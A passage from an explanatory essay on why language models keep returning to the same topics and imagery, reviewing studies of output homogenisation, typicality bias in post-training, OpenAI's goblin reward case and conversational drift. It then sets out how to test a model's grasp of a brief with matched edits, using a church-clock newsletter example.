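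The percentages also don't measure ability. Kwon and Zou point out that GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2% of samples, the lowest rate of any family, but doesn't necessarily do worse than the others on legal benchmarks. They suggest that an explicit task steers a model towards knowledge it rarely shows without one. One example is weak support for a general rule, but the explanation is plausible, and a model that never writes a parish notice when the topic is left open may still write a good one on request.

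### Four hundred essays on anything

The free-writing experiment in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) is closer to how people normally use a model. The researchers asked 20 models from ten providers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to "write about anything you want" in any format and style, and each model wrote 20 essays.

Llama 3.3 70B labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 essays (84%) as "contemplative". The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19 essays) and "lyrical" (17). The models seldom wrote anything informative or instructive, although people mostly ask them for that. The essays varied more in subject than in tone. The most common themes were memory (38 essays) and attention (28), and others included silence, presence, stillness and the ordinary.

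The church-clock meditation would fit comfortably among these essays. It closely resembles what models write when nobody has asked for anything in particular.

The theme counts depend on how the labeller separated the themes. Llama merged labels it classed as near-duplicates but kept silence, stillness and presence apart. If those three were counted as one theme, it might be more common than memory. An editor who wants to know whether a meditation on silence is typical of a model should probably count them together.

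Both experiments included GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Without a chat template, the GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics about half the time. When Wang and colleagues simply asked for a piece of writing, the 20 models as a group overwhelmingly wrote reflective prose. A model's favourite topic therefore depends on how it is prompted.

The pattern changed again when the models had tools. Each model had up to ten turns of "free time" with a command line and web access. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models often got confused by the tools and stopped early. The tools may not account for the whole change, because the prompt was also worded differently and a different model labelled the results, though a labeller is unlikely to confuse a program that draws fractals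 with an essay on memory.

The 84% figure needs caution because no second labeller checked it, and Llama 3.3 70B may use the word "contemplative" freely. In another part of the study, 20 models labelled the same 514 questions, and their agreement on emotional tone was among the weakest of 15 features, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Labelling the tone of a short question differs from labelling that of an essay, but the weak agreement is still a reason to want a second labeller.

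Wang and colleagues also had no human comparison. People told to write about anything might well choose memory too, particularly if they thought someone would judge the result. Nor did the researchers have base models to compare, so they could not tell whether the themes came from pre-training or post-training.

### Choosing the same subjects again

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would return to these subjects when they had other options. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the essays and asked it to write a question that might have prompted each one on Quora, a question-and-answer website. For an essay about fungi, it wrote a chatty question about what makes fungi so special. To make the questions sound human, the researchers included real examples from the site in the prompt and varied the length, grammar and capitalisation.

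Twenty of these questions formed a category that the researchers called "leisure". They added these to 180 real questions in nine other categories, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and product recommendations. Each model was given 900 pairs of questions from different categories and had to choose one question from each pair and then answer it.

A statistical model turned the choices into scores on the Elo scale, which is familiar from chess. It also corrected for the habit, strong in some models, of picking whichever question came first or second. After that correction, the probability of choosing question A over question B depends only on the difference between their scores:

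P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) ÷ 400))

When one option leads another by 200 points, the model picks it about 76% of the time, and when it leads by 600 points, about 97%. Leisure was the top category for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points.

This makes it less likely that the free-writing themes were an accident of one prompt. But only the leisure questions were written by a model, so the other categories may have lost partly because of their wording. Including some model-written questions about faulty printers would have helped show whether the models preferred the topic or the wording. The experiment also let the models choose which question to answer, while a brief usually sets the topic. A model that prefers a question about silence to one about a printer may still answer the printer question without mentioning silence when someone asks it.

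Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. They take no position on whether the models experience anything.

### When the brief names the subject

Most briefs name a subject and leave the treatment open. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied such requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 of them from records of real conversations with GPT-4 and called the collection Infinity-Chat. The requests range from stories to slogans, and none has a single right answer. The researchers then gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, collected 50 replies per request from each model, and reported detailed results for 25 models.

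The replies were compared using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists a and b is (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|), which approaches 1 as their directions align. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between the 50 replies was above 0.8. Replies to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

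Different models also gave similar replies, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar replies to each request came from about eight models on average. Two Qwen models returned the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

The repetition is real, but a good part of the similarity in these numbers comes from answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that replies to different requests are a poor comparison because they share no subject, vocabulary or format. Jiang and colleagues describe the 0.1 to 0.2 range as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. A fairer comparison is between replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares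 it to a thief. Using Jiang and colleagues' shared replies from 43 models, Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, pairs of replies to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

The best-known example in the original study is the request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the replies seemed to fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read the replies and record what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the shared replies and weaving in 3.3%. In 750 new replies from 15 more recent models, rivers appeared in 80.5% and weavers in 13.6%. One image dominated, and many others appeared rarely. Among the new replies that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number of images, calculated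 from the entropy as described earlier, was 1.86.

Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 subjects tested, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus. Without human replies to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models repeat the image more than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from online workers but dropped them as a baseline because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

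They also found that asking for a metaphor from a poet known for startling imagery, or telling the model to avoid what most models would write, reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the replies that the labeller could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. An editor who measures a baseline with only one phrasing could therefore overestimate how strongly the model tends towards its most common image.

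### Half of someone else's story

Ghods, Liu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, an undated student project by six people, including Arjun Menon. They claim in the abstract that any measurable homogenisation disappears once a model gets even a little context. According to a note on the first page, however, the paper was written provocatively for a class, has not been peer reviewed, and probably reveals more about flawed measures of similarity than about language models.

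The project compared four models, including GPT-4o, with people who post fiction on Reddit. In one experiment, the models wrote stories from short prompts that several people had already answered. The models' stories were more alike than the human ones, both in style and in embeddings. In the other experiment, the models received the first half of each of about 100 human stories and wrote the rest. This time the embedding similarities of the human and model texts overlapped, and the models' style varied slightly more than the human writers' did. The results were much the same when the models received 30% or 70% of each story.

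Even with context, one difference remained by the project's own measures. In both experiments, the models' stories leaned more towards positive feeling than the human stories, about 30% of which were negative.

The two studies can both be right because they compared different things. Jiang and colleagues kept the request the same and compared many replies to it. In their story-completion experiment, Ghods and colleagues compared endings to many different beginnings. A model that always wrote the same ending to a given beginning would still produce a varied collection if the beginnings were varied enough. Information theory expresses the relation exactly:

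H(text) = H(text | brief) + I(text; brief)

Here H(text) is the entropy of the texts across all the briefs, H(text | brief) is the average entropy of the texts written to a single brief, and I(text; brief) is the mutual information, or how much the brief narrows down the text. Three invented models, each given four equally likely briefs, show why the difference matters.

| What the model does | H(text) | H(text given brief) | I(text; brief) |
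|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one fixed reply to each brief, different for every brief | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Writes the same meditation on silence every time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Picks one of four themes at random, whatever the brief | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

If someone collected ten replies to a single brief, a model with a fixed reply to each brief would look as repetitive as one that only writes about silence, and a model that picks themes at random would look the most imaginative. Of the three, only the model with fixed replies writes text that depends on the brief.

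Even a high value in the last column would not show that a model understood what it read, since it can respond to the names and setting in half a story without grasping where the plot is going. Ghods and colleagues also did not report what happens when a model writes 50 endings to the same beginning. Those endings could easily be as repetitive as the metaphors about time.

### What a favourite topic shows when any topic will do

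If a brief asks for an essay about anything, an essay on any subject satisfies it. A model that writes about its usual subject, such as memory, hasn't misunderstood the brief, but it hasn't shown that it understood it either, because a model that processed only the word "write" might produce the same essay. The judgement changes if the brief asks for something unexpected, or for ten essays on ten different subjects. A tenth essay on memory would then fail to do what the person wanted.

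An open brief is useful mainly for judging replies to other briefs. Attention was the theme of 28 of the 400 free essays, or 7%. Suppose the editor's own model has the same rate. If 7% of its replies to the church-clock brief are about attention, the lift is 1 and the theme has nothing to do with the clock. If 70% are, the lift is 10 and something in the brief probably prompted the theme, perhaps just the idea of a bell that doesn't ring.

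In both cases, the meditation fails because of what it leaves out. If the useful notice ended with a sentence about enjoying the quiet, it would also contain one of the model's usual themes, but residents could still use it to plan.

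## Why the model returns to the same topics

A baseline shows how often a model writes about silence or memory, but not why. Researchers have proposed several causes. Some topics may be common in the training text, or the people who rate replies may prefer typical writing. A reward intended for one setting can affect how the model writes in others. Developers also train models on text that models wrote, and long exchanges can amplify a slight leaning. These causes can act together, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

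### Common topics in the training text

Pre-training teaches a model to give a high probability to whatever usually comes next, so subjects that people often write about should turn up often in the model's text. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, extend this argument to feelings, reasoning that broad emotions are bound to appear in training text more often than any particular complicated one, so models will tend to reproduce them. They don't count topics in any training set, and outsiders couldn't do so for most models because the developers keep the data private.

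Frequency can't be the whole explanation, because models lose much of their variety after pre-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. They sampled 16 stories per prompt and calculated the effective number of different stories, a measure much like the effective number of options described earlier. The base model scored 6.9, and two assistants built from it scored about 2.6. All three had learned from the same pre-training text, so something in the later training narrowed the range. Frequency may still determine which topics are most likely before that later training begins.

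### A preference for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame this repetition on the ratings that developers use in post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then trains the language model to produce replies with high predicted scores. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters have even a slight preference for such text, training can amplify it.

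The derivation in *Verbalized Sampling* starts with a brief x and a reply y. A reference model, such as the base model, gives the reply a probability π_ref(y | x), which serves as a measure of how typical the reply is. The reward is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the real usefulness of the reply, α is the weight that raters give to typicality, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the brief. Training looks for the model π with the highest value of

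average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best solution has a standard form:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting the first equation into this one turns the typicality bonus into a power, because exp((α ÷ β) × log π_ref) equals π_ref^(α ÷ β). The noise is the same for every reply to the brief, so it cancels. That leaves

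π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α ÷ β) × exp(r_true(x, y) ÷ β)

If several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so each reply's probability after training is proportional to its reference probability raised to the power 1 + α/β. Any positive α makes this power greater than 1, which favours the replies that were already likely.

Suppose α is twice β, so that the power is 3, and the reference model is choosing between three equally good essays.

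| Essay topic | Reference probability | Cubed | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 50% | 0.125 | 78% |
| Attention | 30% | 0.027 | 17% |
| Silence | 20% | 0.008 | 5% |

The effective number of options falls from 2.8 to 1.9, although none of the raters had any particular interest in memory.

The example treats each topic as a single essay, but the formula applies to whole texts. If the 50% for memory were spread evenly over ten essays, each would start at 5%, and memory's total share after training would be only about 3%. The essay on attention would take most of the rest. This sharpening therefore favours a topic that the model nearly always treats in the same way over one that it writes about often but in varied ways.

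To test whether raters reward typicality, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset of replies that people rated for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies with equal correctness ratings and used a base model to calculate each reply's probability. α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Raters were 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to find a reply the more helpful of its pair when the difference in typicality between the two was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

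This is good evidence that raters prefer text that is likely under a base model, but weaker evidence that they prefer it *because* it is typical. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more predictable. The fitted values also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a 200-token reply, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale is about 0.003 on the whole-reply scale, so β would have to be about 0.0014 to produce a power of 3. The fit shows the direction of the bias, but not how much it will narrow a particular model's output.

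### Asking for five replies instead of one

The same theory suggests a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, five separate requests for one joke all produce the same pun about a coffee that got mugged, while a single request for five produces five different jokes. This can work even if the model always gives its most likely reply, because the most likely list of five jokes is varied.

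Zhang and colleagues call the method verbalized sampling. They tested it on models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The diversity score below, measured with embeddings, runs from 0 for identical replies to 100 for replies with nothing in common.

| Task | One reply per request | A plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
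| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The full method raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but the plain list, without probabilities, gave 59% of that gain for stories and 89% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for all the possible answers, or slightly worse. The method also slightly lowered the quality of stories, whose average score from an AI judge fell from 59.3 to 56.5. For someone who wants variety, the useful part of the advice is probably to ask for several different replies at once.

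Asking for several options also helps in judging a model. If a model writes a meditation ten times out of ten but offers a practical notice when asked for five options, it was able to write the notice all along. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models can describe the right spread of answers in one reply, yet give nearly the same answer every time when asked to draw from it. Repetition is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know the alternatives.

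### An early case and a mistaken cause

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. It compared two early OpenAI models, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The post attributed text-davinci-002's behaviour to RLHF, but that model had never gone through RLHF.

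When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model kept replying that the question had no single answer, and it gave many of the tokens a probability above 99%. janus then changed some of the words in the middle of the reply and let the model continue. The model usually worked the change into the next sentence or so, then returned to much the same ending. janus called these endings attractors, a term from mathematics. Making the sampling more random didn't remove them. The model either kept to its template or produced nonsense.

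The two models also differed when asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The base model's choices were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. This counts against the typicality explanation, because raising every probability to the same power would exaggerate the base model's preferences without changing their order, so 42 should have become more common. Across different prompts, the order of the tuned model's choices looked mostly unrelated to the base model's. The comparison isn't exact, since janus thought OpenAI had probably built text-davinci-002 from a different base model with similar behaviour.

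janus later learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002, and published the correction both in the post and separately in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. A follow-up from 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples instead. It also found more collapse in this model than in the RLHF models it examined, and some RLHF models had higher entropy than base models. janus's observations about text-davinci-002 still stand, but its cause was something other than the one in the post's title. By janus's own account, the claim had gone unchallenged through months of conversations with dozens of people.

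### A reward for goblins

A reward can also create a favourite topic that nobody intended. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus relays an anecdote from Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, about a model that OpenAI accidentally trained too hard to produce positive-sounding text. However a story began, the model's continuation ended up at a wedding party. The anecdote is secondhand, but OpenAI has since published a much better documented case.

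OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at first. When it became more obvious with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at which users were seeing the creatures.

ChatGPT offered several personalities, including "Nerdy", whose instructions told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. A general fashion for goblins on the internet would have spread the mentions more evenly.

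OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to outputs with the creature words. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as creature words became more common in training samples with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the instructions.

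OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the words.

OpenAI directly measured the concentration in Nerdy responses and the reward's bias. It infers the spread to other settings from two rates that rose together, but a shared cause, such as a change in the training data, could have raised both. A stronger test would train the same model with and without the reward, and OpenAI doesn't report one. The fall in goblins after OpenAI retired Nerdy doesn't prove that the reward was responsible, because that change also removed instructions that encouraged playful language. OpenAI also gives no absolute rates, so goblins could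 still be rare after a rise of 175%. Even so, a reward that gives higher scores for mentioning goblins is a very plausible reason for a model to learn to mention them, and this explanation is much better supported than most claims about why a model returns to a topic.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how far a trained habit spreads. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on replies that always included the word "goblin", each under one of 15 system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message. They then tested each model under the other prompts. The habit spread widely when learned under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly stayed with the training prompt when learned under some of the others. It tended to spread further when the training prompt produced internal activity close to the model's default. Across the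 goblin experiment and three others, the average correlation between distance from the default and how closely a behaviour stayed confined to its training setting was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the models mentioned goblins far more often under a playful prompt, which might seem a fair stand-in for Nerdy, than under the other prompts. The difference averaged about 62 percentage points. OpenAI's result is compatible with this, because a word can double in frequency in two settings and still be far more common in one of them. However, Zhao and colleagues had their models imitate examples, whereas OpenAI had used a reward. Their experiment therefore confirms that a habit can spread beyond the setting where it was learned, but it doesn't confirm every step of OpenAI's account.

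### Training on text that models wrote

Some of the model's mentions of goblins probably came from its training examples. OpenAI found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example replies. It describes a loop in which a reward makes a word more common in a model's outputs, some of those outputs become training examples, and imitating them makes the word more common still. In the same search, OpenAI also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were relevant.

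OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this loop added. Karouzos and colleagues give a better idea of what imitation can do, because they measured the variety of Olmo 3's replies after each stage. The changes in the table are percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
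| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The developers of Olmo fine-tuned the Think model on about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models. The Instruct model learned from a broader mixture, which included text from several GPT models, and lost less variety during fine-tuning. The two losses aren't directly comparable, because the developers built Instruct on top of the fine-tuned Think model, so its smaller loss is partly a recovery of variety that Think had lost. Six versions that skipped both fine-tuning and preference training kept 93% of the base model's variety on average.

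The Think model had lost most of its variety before preference training, so a bias in its preference data can't explain that loss. But the two models it imitated may have picked up such a bias from their own preference data. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* argues that this happens widely, with so many developers using ChatGPT's text to build rival models that even models without RLHF end up with the same narrowness. The essay gives no measurements, but the Olmo results make the idea credible.

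Findings differ on how steadily the narrowing increases. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes earlier work in which the narrowing increased at every stage of post-training, while Think recovered slightly at the last stage. The studies used different tasks, and one used prompts for random draws instead of ordinary answers, so both results may be right.

Varied wording can hide this kind of repetition. On the story prompts, Think's vocabulary was much more varied than the base model's, but its stories were more alike in meaning. Ten meditations on silence could therefore share hardly any phrases. An AI judge also preferred Think's stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, so a developer who reads one story at a time would have little reason to complain.

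### Drift over long exchanges

When two copies of Claude talk to each other, the conversation can drift towards spiritual bliss, Buddhism and the nature of consciousness. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported this in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, and said the drift was unintended.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the drift to a small bias that accumulates. On this account, Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate and open-minded, and the resulting character was "kind of a hippie". The bias would be too small to detect in an answer about flatworm genetics, but it grows in a long conversation without a task because each message builds on the last. The post compares this to asking ChatGPT to reproduce the same picture hundreds of times, which turns slight changes into gross distortions.

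Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. Suppose the first message has a 1% chance of being about spiritual matters, and each later message multiplies the odds by 1.1. After ten messages the chance is still under 3%. After 50 it is 54%, and after 100 it is 99%.

The calculation explains how a slight leaning could take over, but not why the leaning is spiritual. Claude's character is one possible reason. Another is that the training text may contain many conversations, real or fictional, in which two thoughtful speakers with nothing to do end up discussing consciousness. The blog post calls its account "just a theory".

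Later experiments complicate an explanation based on Claude alone. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted paired conversations into six phases and counted the last two as the spiritual state. Conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those phases within the first half and stayed there. Those between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly remained in the earlier phases. A hippie character would explain this only if models from several companies had one and Claude Haiku 4.5 lacked it. However, the only judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scale was also designed around the spiritual ending, so a conversation that settled on another subject might not have fitted any phase well.

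*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) gives more support to the idea of accumulated bias. Each model that talked to a copy of itself tended towards its own broad region of conversation, as one would expect if models start with different leanings. When two different models talked, some influenced where their partners ended up. Claude Haiku was the hardest to move, scoring 0.266 on a measure of how far the partner shifted its endpoint, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano. A theme in a long exchange may therefore come from the other participant, and the same could be true when that participant is a person who keeps responding warmly to remarks about stillness.

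This kind of amplification has little time to affect a 200-word newsletter notice written in reply to a single message. It is a more likely cause if the editor has been revising the notice with the model for 40 messages and the bell has gradually become symbolic. The editor could easily check by sending the original brief in a new conversation.

### Comprehension of a particular brief

None of these causes proves that the model didn't understand the brief, because everything a model writes has a cause in its training, including the parts that show a good grasp of the request. Raters' tastes or a badly designed reward may have put silence into the meditation, but training also produced the model's ability to work out that six weeks from 3 March is 14 April.

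Under the typicality formula, a model can have a strong bias towards typical text and still respond to what residents need, while a model without that bias might ignore them. Suppose the reference model gives the meditation a probability of 0.9 and the notice 0.1, and the formula raises these probabilities to the power of 3. If the two were equally useful, training would make the meditation 729 times as likely as the notice. The other factor, exp(r_true/β), favours the notice when it is more useful, and the notice becomes the likelier reply once its advantage in r_true exceeds about 6.6β. The formula also doesn't show whether a model reaches the useful reply by representing the residents' plans or by matching the brief's nouns.

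Narrowing might result from a better grasp of the brief, since a model that understands a request should stop producing replies that don't fit it. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with answers that a program can check. On IFEval, the benchmark of countable instructions, 83.4% of the lost variety was still missing when they compared only the replies that followed the instructions, so most of the loss was among acceptable replies. On a set of programming problems, the figure was 38%, so most of the loss came from removing wrong answers.

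## Change the brief and check what changes

Someone who can see only a model's replies can still test part of its comprehension by changing the brief. A model that understood the church-clock brief should keep the substance of its notice when someone rewords the request, and change it when someone alters the request's meaning.

### Writing matched edits

A matched edit changes one thing in a brief and keeps the length, the order of the clauses and as much of the wording as possible the same. If the new version is also longer or more formal, nobody can tell which difference the model responded to. Before collecting any replies, the investigator writes down what a competent writer would change after the edit and what they would leave alone. Both are needed because a test that looked only for changes would pass a model that rewrites everything after any edit.

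| Edit | New wording | What a good reply does | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "For six weeks from 3 March there will be no chimes from the church clock. In 200 words, let residents know through the village newsletter, so that anyone who runs their day by them can make arrangements." | Keeps the dates and the help with planning | Reacting to the wording |
| Reversal | "… the church clock will chime again from 3 March, after six weeks without chimes …" | Announces the return and leaves out 14 April | Writing a stock closure notice |
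| New reader | "Write 200 words for the firm repairing the church clock, telling it that the clock will not chime for six weeks from 3 March, so that its engineers can plan." | Treats the six weeks as time for the work | Writing for residents, whoever the reader is |
| Missing start date | "… will not chime for six weeks, so that …" | Asks for the date or leaves a marked gap | Filling the gap with a guess |
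| Impossible date | "… for six weeks from 30 February …" | Questions the date | Using whatever the brief supplies |

Paraphrases are harder to write than they look. "The church clock falls silent on 3 March" means the same as the original, but the word "silent" might by itself prompt a meditation on silence.

Erik Arakelyan and colleagues, whose study Ananya describes, took precautions against bad paraphrases. They asked six models whether one sentence implied another, then reworded the second sentence. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" became "The sweat had built up on his face." They kept a rewording only if both human evaluators and a copy of the tested model judged it equivalent, and they used only sentences that the model originally got right. On sentences outside their training data, the models still changed as many as 58% of their decisions. Those models are old now, but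 the precautions are still worth copying.

### How many replies, and how to score them

A common rule of thumb gives the number of replies needed for each version of the brief:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the typical success rate and d is the difference that the investigator wants to detect. This number of replies gives about an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With success rates near 50%, a difference of about 45 percentage points needs 20 replies per version, and a 20-point difference needs 100. Twenty replies will therefore reveal a model that ignores an edit altogether, but not one that is slightly worse at handling it.

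Twenty replies to a single paraphrase are also weak evidence about other paraphrases. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its test of the model Minerva-7B, which presented each of 25 facts in five framings. The 125 prompts are not independent, so an ordinary confidence interval would be too narrow. If the five framings of a fact always succeeded or failed together, the 125 prompts would carry no more information than 25. An editor who wants to know whether wording matters in general should therefore spread the replies over several paraphrases.

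The scorer should not know which brief produced each reply. Someone who knows that a text was meant for the repair firm may read engineers into it. The investigator can shuffle all the replies together, remove the briefs, and give the scorer a fixed set of questions:

1. Do the chimes stop or return, and on what date?
2. Does the text give any other date?
3. Who seems to be the reader?
4. What does the text tell that reader to do?
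5. Does it ask for anything or question anything?

The investigator then compares the answers with the list of expected changes. The scorer can't be completely blind, because a notice that mentions 30 February shows which brief it came from, but a fixed form gives the scorer less room to be generous.

As with the labels for a baseline, a second scorer should check a sample. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge to score 5,400 answers to puzzles, and a person independently scored 240 of them. The two agreed closely on which answers were correct, with a kappa (which is read like Krippendorff's alpha) of at least 0.90. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer per puzzle, but found that some puzzles had other sound answers. They counted those as correct in their main results and also reported the stricter scores, which is a sensible way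 to handle a marking scheme that turns out to be too narrow.

### Results for the church-clock brief

Suppose an editor collects 20 replies to each version from one model. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Brief | Good replies out of 20 | What went wrong in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | No return date |
| Paraphrase | 15 | No return date |
| Reversal | 17 | 14 April given as a second date |
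| Repair firm | 8 | Engineers told to set a phone alarm |
| No start date | 9 | "The next six weeks" (7), an invented date (4) |
| 30 February | 4 | 30 February printed (11), another date silently substituted (5) |

The original and the paraphrase differ by one reply, which chance easily explains. The reversal is more informative because its nouns are almost the same as the original's. A model that only matched nouns would write another closure notice, but this model nearly always wrote that the chimes were returning. The stray date of 14 April in three replies looks like a leftover from a closure notice.

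The model did much worse with the repair firm, scoring 8 out of 20 (95% confidence interval 22% to 61%, compared with 64% to 95% for the reversal). It seems to understand what is happening to the clock more reliably than who needs to know about it. An editor could trust this model to write a notice to residents but still check anything it writes for other readers.

"The next six weeks" is a failure because residents will count the six weeks from whatever day they open the newsletter. Replacing 30 February with 1 March suggests that the model detected the problem, but the editor doesn't find out and may print the wrong date. The scorer should record silent corrections separately from outright failures and open questions.

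In total, 69 of the 120 replies in the table were good (57.5%). That percentage doesn't show the most useful result, which is that the model handles some kinds of change well and others badly.

### Where the silence comes from

In the same invented experiment, 12 of the 20 replies to the original brief include a few sentences about silence or stillness, though most of them also give the dates. The baseline from open briefs described earlier would show whether the model often writes about silence. A matched brief about another service gives a closer comparison because it keeps the form, reader and purpose the same. For example, the editor could ask for a notice that the village bus will not run for six weeks from 3 March, so that people who rely on it can plan. A library would be a poor choice because people associate libraries with quiet.

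Changing the purpose of the clock brief to "so that people can enjoy the quiet" adds another comparison. The next table shows three invented models and the number of replies, out of 20, in which each wrote about silence.

| Model | Clock, to plan | Bus, to plan | Clock, to enjoy the quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | 13 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 18 |

Model A writes about silence whatever the notice is for, so the topic is unrequested and unrelated to the clock. Model B writes about silence only when the subject is a clock that doesn't chime. The theme is relevant to that subject, but the model uses it just as often when residents only need to plan. Model C uses the theme when the notice's purpose calls for it. An editor who saw only the first column could not tell A from B.

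One bus notice might be unusual, so it is worth repeating the comparison with another service, such as the recycling collection.

### Instructions about bonito flakes

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested comprehension by altering the instructions. They gave models the same kind of task as Arakelyan did, deciding whether one sentence implied another, and wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the two sentences. Some asked the right question, such as whether the first sentence justified the second. Misleading templates asked something else, such as whether the text was grammatical or was sports news. Irrelevant templates inserted an unrelated remark, such as one about boiling bonito flakes for too long, and null templates added no words.

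Most of the models learned the task from between 4 and 256 examples. They learned just as fast with an irrelevant remark as with a proper instruction, whether they had 235 million parameters or, like GPT-3, 175 billion. Some misleading instructions slowed learning and others did no harm, and which ones slowed it depended on the model. The null templates were the worst overall.

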